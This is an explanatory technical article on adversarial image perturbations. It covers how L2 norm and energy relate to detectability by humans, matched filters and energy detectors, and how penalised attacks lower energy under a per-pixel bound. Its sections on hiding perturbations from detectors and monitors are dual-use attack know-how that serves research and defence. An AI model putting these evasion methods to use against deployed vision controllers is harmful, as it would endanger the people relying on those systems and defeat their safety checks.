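# Are lower-energy adversarial images harder to notice? Perturbation energy, the L2 norm and detectability

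## What are perturbation energy, the L2 norm and detectability?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a neural network err. If the image is a list x of pixel values and the change is a list δ of the same length, the network receives x + δ. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in networks that recognised handwritten digits and photographs. For every network and every sample they tried, they found an altered image that the network misclassified and that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

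The usual example of an adversarial image is a photograph of a panda to which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports. They computed the pattern in one step, using what they called the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the network's error shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error, and the method moves every value by the same small amount, ε, in that direction. In the panda picture, ε matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

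Attackers in these studies keep the change small mainly for concealment. A larger ε fools the network more often but is easier for a human to detect, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used package. Researchers have mostly accepted without checking that larger changes are easier to detect. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured the size of an attack by some norm of the pixel changes. A fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, and half used it because other papers did.

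Unlike a classifier, which only labels a picture, a policy is a function that maps observations to actions in a game-playing agent or a robot. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) perturbed the screen images that trained agents received in four Atari games. In their Pong example, the agent picks a good move when it receives the clean image but misses the ball and loses the point when it receives the perturbed one. The robot policies in *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) take richer inputs, mapping camera images and a written instruction directly to movements.

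The action then changes the next image. A paddle in the wrong place, or an arm that has reached too far, appears in the following frame even if nobody perturbs that frame. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a robustness benchmark for simulated robot control from images, describes how one perturbed observation can alter the current action, the states that follow and the total reward. An attack on a policy may therefore involve hundreds of perturbations in a row, and it also leaves traces in behaviour, which an attack on a photograph classifier does not.

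### Measuring the size of a change

Let n be the number of pixel values in an image: height times width times colour channels. On a scale where 0 is the darkest value and 1 the brightest, the L2 norm of a perturbation is

||δ||₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

The energy of a perturbation δ is its squared L2 norm, ||δ||₂². Dividing the energy by n, the number of pixel values, and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, ||δ||₂/√n, which is the typical change per pixel value. Image compression engineers often express the RMS change on a logarithmic scale as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). For pixel values from 0 to 1, PSNR = −20 log₁₀(RMS), so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. If n and the pixel scale are known, any one of these four measures determines the other three. Halving every pixel change halves the norm and the RMS change, reduces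 the energy to a quarter, and raises the PSNR by about 6 dB.

The L∞ bound works differently. It limits the largest change to any single value: |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, with the same ε everywhere, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial images, explains. The bound fixes a ceiling on the L2 norm and nothing more. Each squared change is at most ε², so n of them sum to at most nε², and therefore

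0 ≤ ||δ||₂ ≤ ε√n.

Huang and colleagues used this conversion to make attacks with different constraints comparable. If one attack could change every value by up to ε, they allowed another a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to ε√n.

An attacker can reach most of that range. For a 224×224×3 colour image with ε = 8/255, changing a single value by the full ε gives a norm of 0.03, and changing all 150,528 values by ε gives 12.2. Both perturbations meet the same bound, but their energies differ by a factor of 150,528. An attacker can also reach a norm of 6.1 either by changing every value by half of ε or by changing a quarter of the values by the full ε. These two perturbations have equal energy, but the first looks like a faint haze and the second like scattered, stronger dots.

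The fast gradient sign method reaches the maximum L2 norm for a given ε, because it changes every value by exactly ε wherever the gradient is not zero. The norm is slightly lower on real images because pixel values have to stay within the valid range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that attack software clips them to that range. A pixel that is already almost white, for example, cannot get brighter by the full ε.

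With every value moved by the full ε and no clipping, three cases come out as follows.

| Image | n | ε | Largest L2 norm | Largest energy | RMS change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64×3 | 12,288 | 24/255 | 10.4 | 108.8 | 0.094 | 20.5 dB |
| 224×224×3 | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 | 148.2 | 0.031 | 30.1 dB |
| 84×84×4 (Pong agent's input) | 28,224 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 60.0 dB |

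The 224-pixel image has the larger L2 norm, and therefore the larger energy, even though its change is fainter. Its side is 3.5 times as long as the other image's, so √n is 3.5 times as large, but each value changes by only a third as much. Its norm is therefore 3.5/3, or about 1.17, times as large (12.2 compared with 10.4). L2 norms and energies are comparable only between images of the same size and pixel scale. RMS change or PSNR is safer for comparing images of different sizes, though neither reflects where in the image the changes fall.

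The same problem affects published numbers. Szegedy and colleagues found that a small digit-recognising network failed on its whole training set at an average RMS change of 0.058, and that the photograph classifier AlexNet failed at about 0.0065. A digit image has 784 pixels, so 0.058 corresponds to an L2 norm of 1.6. If AlexNet's figure uses the same formula and scale, and its input was the usual 224×224×3, then 0.0065 corresponds to a norm of 2.5. The photographs would then have the larger norm, even though their RMS change was about nine times smaller.

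Papers also differ in what they report under the name. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 norm but reported the root-mean-square (RMS) change. The "ℓ2" distance in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is also an RMS figure, normalised by the number of pixels. Sen and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 255, which makes every norm 255 times larger than on the 0 to 1 scale. The panda's ε of 0.007 is in GoogLeNet's internal units, whereas one 8-bit step on the 0 to 1 scale is 1/255, or 0.0039.

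Bounds vary a lot even within one study. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, attacked four world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change when a robot acts. They used values of ε from 2/255 to 16/255. For images of the same size, going from the smallest ε to the largest would multiply the largest possible norm by 8 and the largest possible energy by 64. The lowest possible PSNR would drop from 42 dB to 24 dB.

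Pong is an extreme case. An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of an 8-bit step, and Huang and colleagues report that the perturbed frames become indistinguishable from the originals once converted to 8-bit images. Perturbations of that size still cut the agents' scores by half or more in many of their tests. But an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store a perturbation that small, so it matters only where an attacker can alter the pixel values after the image has left that format.

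### Who is looking, and with what information

Detectability is how well a specific observer, with specific information, can tell perturbed inputs from clean ones. The same perturbation can be obvious to one observer and invisible to another, so a claim about detectability is incomplete unless it specifies the observer. Four kinds of observer matter for systems that act on images.

An altered image is easiest to spot when the viewer has the clean image beside it, since any difference gives the answer. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reserve the word "indistinguishable" for this comparison with the original, and they treat it as a matter of degree, expressed as the probability that the viewer can tell the two apart. The experiment by Sen and colleagues comes close to this setting. Participants began with an unmodified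 photograph, pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation step by step, and stopped when they first saw a difference. They could step back to the clean photograph at any time.

A person without the clean image can only judge whether the picture looks genuine. Gilmer and colleagues call an input that passes this test "non-suspicious". The test can be much more lenient than a comparison with the original. A photograph that is slightly brighter all over, or shifted by a few pixels, has a large L2 distance from its original but may look ordinary, while a patch of coloured speckle on a clear sky may be noticeable at far lower energy. Someone checking a camera feed usually has no clean image, because the camera delivers only one version of each moment. Sen and colleagues note, as a limitation of their own design, that a real inspector may never have the original.

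Someone watching the machine behave may not see the camera image at all. A safety driver looks at the road, and a technician next to a robot arm looks at the arm. They can notice a perturbation only through its effect on the machine's behavior, such as a swerve, a hesitation or a dropped object. A perturbation too small for an 8-bit image to store still makes the Pong agent miss the ball, which any spectator can see. Sometimes nobody is watching. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that a system checking millions of faces exists so that no person has to look at each one, and he therefore doubts that attackers need imperceptible changes at all.

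An automated detector is a program that computes a score from the image, the network's internal activity or a run of actions, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can register smaller differences in pixel values than any eye can see or screen can display, so software may still detect a perturbation that people cannot see. Detection also depends on what the attacker and defender know about each other. An attack method that does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed family of inputs, and Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender who moves second can learn to recognise that family statistically. In an adaptive attack, the attacker moves second and designs the perturbation around the detector, so the defender no longer has a fixed family to learn.

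### Scoring an observer

An observer who labels inputs "altered" or "clean" has a hit rate, which is the share of perturbed inputs flagged as altered, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs flagged by mistake. The hit rate alone is not very informative, because an observer who flags everything scores 100%. When a camera feeds a controller, whether a detector is usable can depend on its false-positive rate. At 30 frames a second, a false-positive rate of 1% per frame produces about 18 false alarms a minute.

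Both rates move together when the observer becomes more or less cautious. The sensitivity index, d′ ("d prime"), separates that caution from the ability to tell the inputs apart. It supposes that each input produces some internal response, a feeling of oddness in a person or a score in a program, and that these responses follow bell curves of equal width for clean and perturbed inputs. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. In terms of the rates,

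d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate),

where z converts a proportion into its position on the standard bell curve. An observer with 84% hits and 16% false positives has a d′ of about 2. So does a more cautious one with 50% hits and 2.3% false positives. They are equally good at telling the inputs apart and differ only in how much oddness they tolerate before raising an alarm. For one idealised observer d′ is simply proportional to the L2 norm, which is where the theoretical case for low energy starts.

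Experimenters often use a two-choice test to avoid the question of how cautious the observer is. The observer sees a clean and a perturbed version of the same image in random order and has to pick the perturbed one. Guessing gives 50% correct answers. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, the share of correct answers depends only on d′.

| d′ | Correct in a two-choice test | Hit rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
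|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 76% | 9% |
| 2 | 92% | 37% |
| 3 | 98% | 75% |

If an observer who is right 92% of the time in a two-choice test had to monitor frames with false alarms on no more than 1% of clean ones, the same sensitivity would catch only a little over a third of the perturbed frames. The two-choice test also supplies the clean image, which a monitor in the field normally lacks, so its results apply more readily to the first of the four observers than to the others.

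Many attack papers don't test human observers and report a similarity score instead. SSIM (structural similarity index) compares two images in small windows. It multiplies scores for how closely they match in average brightness, how closely they match in contrast, and how closely their patterns of light and dark vary together, giving 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes both images through a neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal features, so a lower score means the images are more alike.

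Both scores are designed to capture aspects of appearance that a plain sum of squares misses, and how well they match human sight has to be tested by experiment. Neither score measures detection. An SSIM of 0.98, for example, does not give a hit rate or a false-positive rate, and computing it requires the clean image, which two of the four observers never have and a detector seldom has.

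## Why would a smaller L2 norm make a perturbation harder to detect?

The theory comes from radar and radio engineering, where the problem is to tell whether a recording contains a faint signal or only noise. The same mathematics applies to an image, with the perturbation δ as the signal and the random flicker w of the pixel values as the noise. Suppose a detector has an exact, noise-free prediction of the scene and subtracts it from the camera frame. That leaves a list r of n residuals, one per pixel value, where r = w on a clean frame and r = w + δ on a perturbed frame.

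The textbook version assumes that the noise is Gaussian, so it follows a bell curve, and white, so every pixel value has the same noise standard deviation σ and the noise in one value gives no information about the noise in another. It also assumes that the attacker chooses δ without seeing w. Real images violate all of these assumptions to some degree, but the simple case gives exact formulas to start from.

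### A detector that has the pattern

Suppose first that the detector has a copy of δ and only needs to decide whether it is present. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, shows that the best test compares how probable r would be with and without the perturbation, and raises an alarm when the ratio passes a threshold. No other test has a higher hit rate at the same false-positive rate. For white Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the ratio is

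log [p(r | perturbed) / p(r | clean)] = (||r||₂² − ||r − δ||₂²) / (2σ²) = (rᵀδ − ½||δ||₂²) / σ²,

where rᵀδ means r₁δ₁ + r₂δ₂ + … + rₙδₙ. Only that sum changes from frame to frame, so the detector can multiply each residual by the matching entry of the pattern, add up the products and compare the total with a threshold. Engineers call this a matched filter. According to TU Berlin's *Detection of Known Signals in AWGN*, a teaching text, no other linear filter gives a higher ratio of signal to noise at its output.

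The sensitivity index follows from the average and the spread of that total, which Wu, in *Signal Detection*, a set of lecture slides, works out step by step. On clean frames the average is 0, because the noise averages to 0. On perturbed frames the pattern adds δᵀδ, which is the energy ||δ||₂². Each product wᵢδᵢ has variance σ²δᵢ², and the noise values are independent, so the variances add up to σ²||δ||₂². Adding a fixed pattern moves the bell curve without widening it, so the spread is the same on both kinds of frame. Dividing the distance between the averages by the standard deviation gives

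d′ = ||δ||₂² / (σ||δ||₂) = ||δ||₂ / σ.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of the log ratio above, taken over perturbed frames. On those frames rᵀδ averages ||δ||₂², so

KL = (||δ||₂² − ½||δ||₂²) / σ² = ||δ||₂² / (2σ²) = d′²/2.

Swapping the clean and perturbed frames doesn't change the divergence, because the two bell curves have equal width. Halving every pixel change halves d′, which cuts the divergence to a quarter.

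The divergence is useful because it limits how well any detector can perform, whatever the distributions. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) states the standard inequality relating the divergence to a test's two error rates and applies it to an agent's whole sequence of observations, where even large perturbations can have a divergence near zero. The limit can be loose, though. At d′ = 1 the divergence is 0.5, and the inequality allows a hit rate of up to about 42% at a 1% false-positive rate, but with Gaussian noise the best test reaches only 9% at that false-positive rate.

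Neither formula depends on where the changes are placed. Iowa State University's course notes *Coherent Detection* state that, in white Gaussian noise, detection performance depends on the signal only through its energy. A matched filter therefore detects a faint haze and scattered dots of the same energy equally well.

### A detector without the pattern

A defender rarely knows the exact pattern, because most attacks compute a new one for each image. If every direction of change is equally likely, the only useful information in r is its length. The detector adds up the squared residuals and raises an alarm when the total is too large. This test is called an energy detector, and Urkowitz (1967) analysed it in *Energy detection of unknown deterministic signals*. It takes little computation, and *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025)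 describes it as the most common way to check whether a radio channel is in use, though it performs badly when the signal is weak compared with the noise.

Let S be the sum of the squared residuals divided by σ². On clean frames, S follows a chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of n squared standard bell-curve values. Its average is n and its variance is 2n. On perturbed frames each square expands to (wᵢ + δᵢ)² = wᵢ² + 2wᵢδᵢ + δᵢ². The middle term averages to zero, so the average of S rises by ||δ||₂²/σ². Measured in clean-frame standard deviations, the separation is

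||δ||₂² / (σ²√(2n)).

The separation between the two curves is proportional to the square of the norm, so halving every pixel change divides the separation by four. The perturbed curve is also slightly wider, with variance 2n + 4||δ||₂²/σ², but the extra width matters little when the perturbation is weak.

A 64×64 colour image has n = 12,288 values. With noise of σ = 5/255 and an RMS change of 1/255, or one 8-bit step, the perturbation's L2 norm is √12,288/255 = 0.435. If the pattern is known, d′ = √12,288/5, or about 22. If it is unknown, the separation is about 3.1, which is the energy divided by σ² (12,288/25 = 491.5) and then by √(2n) = √24,576 = 156.8.

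| RMS change, in 8-bit steps | L2 norm | d′, known pattern | Separation, unknown pattern | Hit rate at 1% false positives, unknown pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.435 | 22 | 3.1 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.217 | 11 | 0.8 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 0.109 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 2% |

In an 8-bit image, changing a quarter of the values by one step gives an RMS change of half a step. With the perturbation reduced this much, the energy detector goes from catching most perturbed frames to catching almost none, while the matched filter still catches essentially all of them, at d′ = 11. To bring the matched filter down to d′ = 1, the attacker could change only 25 of the 12,288 values by one step each.

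*Robust Data Interpretation for Perturbed Nulling Interferometers* (Huber, Dannert et al., 2025) simulates a search for faint planets in telescope data, and treats the known-signal test as the upper limit on performance and the energy detector as the lower limit. Image detectors could perform anywhere between these limits. If an attacker adds the same pattern to every image (a universal perturbation), a defender who recovers it once can build a matched filter. A defender who only knows that an attack favours certain kinds of pattern can still do better than an energy detector.

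The two tests can also disagree about which perturbation is easier to find. Suppose the earlier pair of colour images, 224×224 with ε = 8/255 and 64×64 with ε = 24/255, have the same noise level. The larger image's perturbation has a slightly larger norm, so a matched filter finds it slightly more easily. The energy detector's separation is about 2.6 times as large for the smaller image, because there are far fewer noisy values to add up. Even in this simplest setting, the L2 norm ranks perturbations across image sizes by detectability only if the detector knows the perturbation's pattern.

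### Errors in the noise level

*Novel energy detection using uniform noise distribution* (2014) points out that an energy detector needs an accurate value of σ to set its threshold. In the worked example, the perturbation raises the total by 491.5, or 4% of the expected 12,288. If the camera's noise variance rises by 4% because the light dims or the gain changes, the total rises by the same amount without an attack. Halving the pixel change reduces the perturbation's effect to 1%, so a 1% rise in variance is enough to match it. A lower-energy perturbation is therefore also harder to distinguish from an error in the noise estimate.

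Banta (1978), in *Energy Detection of Unknown Deterministic Signals in the Presence of Jamming*, estimated the unknown noise level from a separate set of noise samples. That estimate has its own errors, so with one separate clean noise frame of the same size, the separation in the example falls from 3.1 to about 2.2. *Generalized Energy Detection Under Generalized Noise Channels* (2020) considers tests that sum a power of each residual's size other than its square, and finds that lower powers make the threshold less sensitive to errors in the noise estimate.

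Attackers can also misuse the comparison with noise. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026), a paper on attacking quantum classifiers, sets its L2 budget in proportion to the square root of the number of input values, on the grounds that a perturbation whose L2 norm is no larger than that of natural noise cannot be distinguished from noise by that norm. This is true if the perturbation replaces the noise. But adding a perturbation to a frame that already contains noise of the same L2 norm roughly doubles the total energy, and with n = 12,288 the energy detector's separation would be about 78.

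### Correlated noise

In most camera images the noise in neighbouring pixels is related, for instance because the camera fills in missing colour values from nearby pixels and compression processes pixels in blocks. A table Σ, called the covariance matrix, records how the noise values vary together. Multiplying the residuals by Σ^(−1/2), a step called whitening, turns the noise back into white noise with a standard deviation of 1. It also turns the pattern into Σ^(−1/2)δ. The earlier formula then applies to the transformed pattern, and its L2 norm gives

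d′ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), with KL = ½δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

When the noise in different values is correlated, perturbations of equal energy can differ greatly in detectability. The Iowa State notes give an example with two values, each with noise variance σ² and with correlation ρ between them. If ρ = 0.9, the noise usually pushes both values the same way. A perturbation that pushes both equally in the same direction resembles the noise, and its d′ is ||δ||₂/(σ√1.9), or 0.73 ||δ||₂/σ. If the perturbation raises one value and lowers the other by the same amount, d′ is ||δ||₂/(σ√0.1), or 3.2 ||δ||₂/σ. At equal energy, the second d′ is 4.4 times the first, so the same-sign perturbation would need 19 times the energy to be as easy to detect.

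In general, a perturbation is hardest to detect along the directions in which the noise varies most, and easiest along those in which it varies least. If the noise tends to brighten or darken neighbouring pixels together, a smooth change is harder to detect than a fine checkerboard of the same energy.

A defender has to estimate Σ before using the test. Huber and colleagues note that an observation containing a planet mixes signal and noise, so they assume that the noise covariance can be estimated from a separate calibration star. A camera defender would similarly need frames known to be clean. If the estimate is poor, the test performs worse than the formula predicts.

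### Noise that does not follow a bell curve

Noise with more extreme values than a bell curve would produce is often modeled with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. According to the Iowa State notes, the best test for a known pattern in Laplace noise limits the influence of large residuals, because they occur often even without a signal.

Under Laplace noise, the perturbation's shape matters even if the noise values are independent. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a change of size s in one value contributes u + e^(−u) − 1 to the divergence, where u = √2·s/σ. This is roughly proportional to s² when s is small, as in the Gaussian case, but grows only about as fast as s when s is large. Changing all 12,288 values in the example by one 8-bit step gives a total divergence of about 448. Changing just 48 values by 16 steps each has the same energy but gives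 about 170. Under Gaussian noise, both would give 246. Strong isolated dots are harder to detect in Laplace noise because the noise itself produces similar dots.

### A perturbation chosen after seeing the noise

An attack that follows the network's gradient starts from the recorded frame, noise included, so δ can depend on w. Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin (2024), in *Can we spot a fake?*, worked out how much this could help an attacker whose only aim is to hide. If the attacker must add a change of at least some minimum L2 norm but can otherwise choose it freely, the change can remain undetectable in Gaussian noise until that minimum reaches about 2σ√n. The attacker adds δ = −2w, which reverses the sign of every noise value. Reversed noise is exactly as probable as the original, so no test can tell them apart. In the worked example, this perturbation has an L2 norm of about 4.3, ten times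 the norm that gave d′ = 22 for a known pattern chosen in advance.

*Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples* (Smirnov, 2024) studies changes that move every value up or down by the same amount a, as the fast gradient sign method does. If the attacker fixes the signs in advance, an energy detector succeeds once a is well above σ/n^(1/4). In the worked example, its separation reaches 1 when a is a little over half an 8-bit step. An attacker who sees the noise before choosing the signs can avoid detection up to about 2.2σ/√(ln n), while at least one test can detect the change above about 3.1σ/√(ln n). For n = 12,288, those limits are 3.6 and 5.1 steps, but Smirnov proved them for very large n, so they are only a rough guide here.

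Attackers probably can't use much of this freedom. Reversing the noise doesn't control what the network outputs, and Smirnov's method for hiding a change of fixed norm picks the altered frame at random from all frames with the right length and distance from the original. An attacker who wants a particular error has to choose a direction of change that causes it, and that choice may leave a statistical trace. Still, these results show that a large norm alone does not guarantee detection.

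Detectability also depends on which changes the attacker can make. In an example from Mendelson and colleagues, every allowed change has the same norm, but half of that norm always falls on one particular value, so a defender can watch that value alone. Changes of a fixed size can leave a similar weakness, which an energy detector does not exploit. *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection* (Huang, 2026) sums cos(πrᵢ/a) over all the residuals. For clean Gaussian noise, this sum is usually positive if a is not too small. Moving every value up or down by a reverses the sign of each term, so a positive sum becomes negative whichever directions the attacker chose.

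### Clean images and real scenes

A detection program that has the exact clean image x can subtract it from the received image, which removes the scene and its noise and leaves δ. In the formulas σ is then 0, so any non-zero change is detectable, and lowering the energy hides the change only if rounding to 8 bits removes it altogether. A person comparing the same two images can still miss a small change.

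Most detectors don't have the clean image or the exact prediction of the scene assumed so far, so they have to estimate the clean frame from neighbouring pixels, earlier frames or a trained model. Their estimation errors add to the noise. If these errors are white and Gaussian and bring the total standard deviation to 20/255, the known pattern's d′ in the example falls from 22 to 5.5, and the energy detector's separation falls from 3.1 to 0.2. A better model of the scene can therefore make the same perturbation much easier to find.

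Prediction errors also vary across an image, because a clear sky is easier to predict than foliage. If the errors are independent and each value has its own standard deviation σᵢ, d′² is the sum of δᵢ²/σᵢ². If σᵢ is 2/255 in the sky and 20/255 in the leaves, a perturbation in the sky has ten times the d′ of one with the same L2 norm in the leaves. Mendelson and colleagues note that real data are rarely Gaussian. Their guarantee that a large enough change is detectable holds for any distribution, but their proof that smaller changes can stay hidden needs stronger conditions, including independent values, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are rarely independent.

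### Shrinking a pattern or replacing it

Lowering a perturbation's energy makes it harder to detect if its shape, the noise and the observer stay the same. Halving every entry of δ halves d′ for the matched filter, even in correlated Gaussian noise, and reduces the energy detector's separation to a quarter of its original value.

Between patterns of different shape, energy gives only a range. If λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest noise variances in any direction, then

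||δ||₂/√λ_max ≤ d′ ≤ ||δ||₂/√λ_min.

In the two-value example, switching from a same-sign change to an opposite-sign change with a tenth of the energy raises d′ from 0.73 to 1.0 in the same units. Attackers who want less energy usually rerun the optimisation with a tighter limit or a penalty on size, which can produce a new pattern instead of a fainter copy of the old one. The theory alone doesn't guarantee that the new pattern is harder to detect.

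## How can regularisation lower energy when the largest change per pixel is fixed?

Attackers who target image-based controllers usually limit the largest change to any pixel value, which is an L∞ bound, and set no separate limit on energy. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the L∞ bound is common for image-based tasks such as Atari games, and that the L2 norm is usually preferred when a controller receives physical measurements. Under an L∞ bound of ε, the energy of a perturbation to n pixel values can be anything from 0 to nε². Regularisation lowers the energy by subtracting a penalty for the perturbation's size from the attack's objective, so that a pixel changes a lot only if the change increases the network's error enough to outweigh the penalty.

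### Why a sign attack uses so much energy

Let g be the gradient of the network's loss, which is the number that measures its error. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by about

g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

This predicted rise is the gain. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. A term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, which gives the fast gradient sign method. Its gain is ε||g||₁, where ||g||₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, and its energy is nε², the most that the bound allows. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives the same perturbation from a general formula that covers many norms. For the L∞ norm, the size of each gradient entry cancels out and only its sign remains. A pixel value with a gradient of 0.001 therefore changes as much as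 one with a gradient of 4, using the same energy but adding only 1/4,000 as much to the gain.

Attacks with several steps come close to this maximum only under some settings. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats small sign steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result to the bound. In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 86.9% of pixel values were at the bound after seven steps on small photographs with ε = 8/255, so the energy was at least 86.9% of the maximum. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten steps of 1.6/255 with ε = 16/255, so a value that starts at zero reaches the bound only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. One attack in that paper, MI-FGSM, follows a running average of past gradients and had an average PSNR of 26.9 dB without a penalty. A perturbation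 at the bound everywhere would have a PSNR of 24.0 dB, so MI-FGSM used only about half of the maximum energy.

### Charging for energy

The penalised attack keeps the same bound and solves

maximise g·δ − λ||δ||₂², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The pixel values still separate. For one value the objective is gᵢδᵢ − λδᵢ², a parabola that opens downwards. Its slope, gᵢ − 2λδᵢ, is zero at δᵢ = gᵢ/(2λ). If that peak lies outside the bound, the parabola is still rising when δᵢ reaches the bound, so the best choice is the bound itself. The solution is therefore

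δᵢ = gᵢ/(2λ), clipped to the range from −ε to ε.

Values with |gᵢ| of at least 2λε change by the full ε, as in the sign attack. All others change in proportion to their gradient, so values that contribute little to the attack change only slightly.

For four pixel values with g = (4, 2, 1, 0.5) and ε = 1, the sign attack changes each value by 1, for a gain of 7.5 and an energy of 4. With 2λ = 2, the formula gives changes of (2, 1, 0.5, 0.25) before clipping and (1, 1, 0.5, 0.25) after it. The gain is then 4 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 6.625, and the energy is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 2.3125. This is 42% less energy and 12% less gain than the sign attack.

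| 2λ | Perturbation | Gain | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 7.5 | 4 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 0.5) | 7.25 | 3.25 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0.5, 0.25) | 6.625 | 2.3125 |
| 4 | (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) | 5.31 | 1.33 |
| 8 | (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625) | 2.66 | 0.33 |

A very small λ has no effect, because even the weakest value reaches the bound. A very large λ shrinks the perturbation towards zero, and the attack fails. From 2λ = 4 upwards, no value needs clipping, and each doubling of λ halves the perturbation's strength without changing its pattern. For a known pattern in Gaussian noise, this also halves d′. When 2λ is between 0.5 and 4, the penalty changes the pattern's shape as well as its energy, so that result doesn't apply.

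The attacker could also save energy by running the sign attack with a smaller ε. A gain of 6.625 would then require an ε of 0.883 and an energy of 3.12. The penalised perturbation achieves the same gain with 26% less energy because it makes smaller changes where they contribute least to the gain.

### Limiting the L2 norm directly

Instead of choosing λ, an attacker can cap the L2 norm at r and keep the per-pixel bound. In the linear model this gives the same perturbations. Suppose the penalised solution δ* has norm r. Any other allowed perturbation with norm at most r has no greater penalty, so if it had a larger gain it would score higher than δ* on the penalised objective, which δ* already maximises. Each cap below the sign attack's norm therefore corresponds to some λ. In practice, an attacker who sets a cap fixes the energy while the gain varies between images, whereas one who sets λ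 fixes how much gain each extra unit of energy must bring, and the energy varies.

Without the per-pixel bound, the best perturbation of norm r points straight along the gradient, δ = r·g/||g||₂, and its gain is r||g||₂. To compare it with the sign attack, suppose the gradient entries are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. For large n, ||g||₁ is then close to ns√(2/π) and ||g||₂ is close to s√n. The two gains are equal when

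r·s√n = ε·ns√(2/π), so r² = (2/π)·nε².

A step along the gradient therefore matches the sign attack's gain with 2/π, or about 64%, of its energy. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) gives the cosine of the angle between the sign step and the gradient as ||g||₁/(√n·||g||₂) when no gradient entry is zero. The energy ratio is the square of this cosine for any gradient, and equals 0.66 in the four-value example.

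But at equal gain, the lower-energy perturbation breaks the per-pixel bound. Each change is 0.8ε times a value drawn from a standard normal distribution, so about 21% of the pixel values would change by more than ε. In a 224×224 colour image, the largest change would be around 3.6ε. Adding the penalty while keeping the bound reduces energy by a larger percentage than gain. For the same Gaussian gradients, setting 2λε = s/2 cuts the energy by 26% and the gain by 4%, while 2λε = s cuts them by 48% and 14%.

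Matching the largest possible norms of two attacks, as Huang and colleagues did, doesn't save any energy. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) also matched these norms on 224×224 colour images, with a limit of 3/255 for its L∞ attack and a norm of 5 for its L2 attack. At equal energy, the L2 attack's better direction produces more gain, about 25% more for Gaussian gradients.

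### Results at one bound

Dai and colleagues compared three penalties on 1,000 photographs, all with ε = 16/255. They computed the perturbations on one network and averaged success over that network and seven others. The row without a penalty is for MI-FGSM. The energy values, given as a share of nε², are approximate because they are calculated from the average PSNR.

| Penalty | Success | PSNR | Share of maximum energy | LPIPS |
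|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 26.9 dB | 52% | 0.289 |
| L2 norm | 44.6% | 28.4 dB | 37% | 0.258 |
| L1 norm | 42.4% | 28.7 dB | 34% | 0.241 |
| L∞ norm | 44.2% | 29.5 dB | 29% | 0.198 |

The L2 penalty reduced the energy by about 28%, and the success rate rose slightly. Dai and colleagues penalised the norm rather than its square, but in the linear model both penalties give perturbations of the same clipped form. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the penalised attacks also used a different update rule, which tracks the penalty with a second set of variables and subtracts them from each step.

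They preferred the L∞ penalty, which is based on the largest single change. The largest change still reached ε in most of their tests, but they suggest that fewer values did. Adding this penalty to seven base attacks raised PSNR by 0.5 to 2.6 dB, which means 10% to 45% less energy. The attacks' success rate rose by up to 1.8 percentage points in six cases and fell from 96.1% to 95.7% in the seventh.

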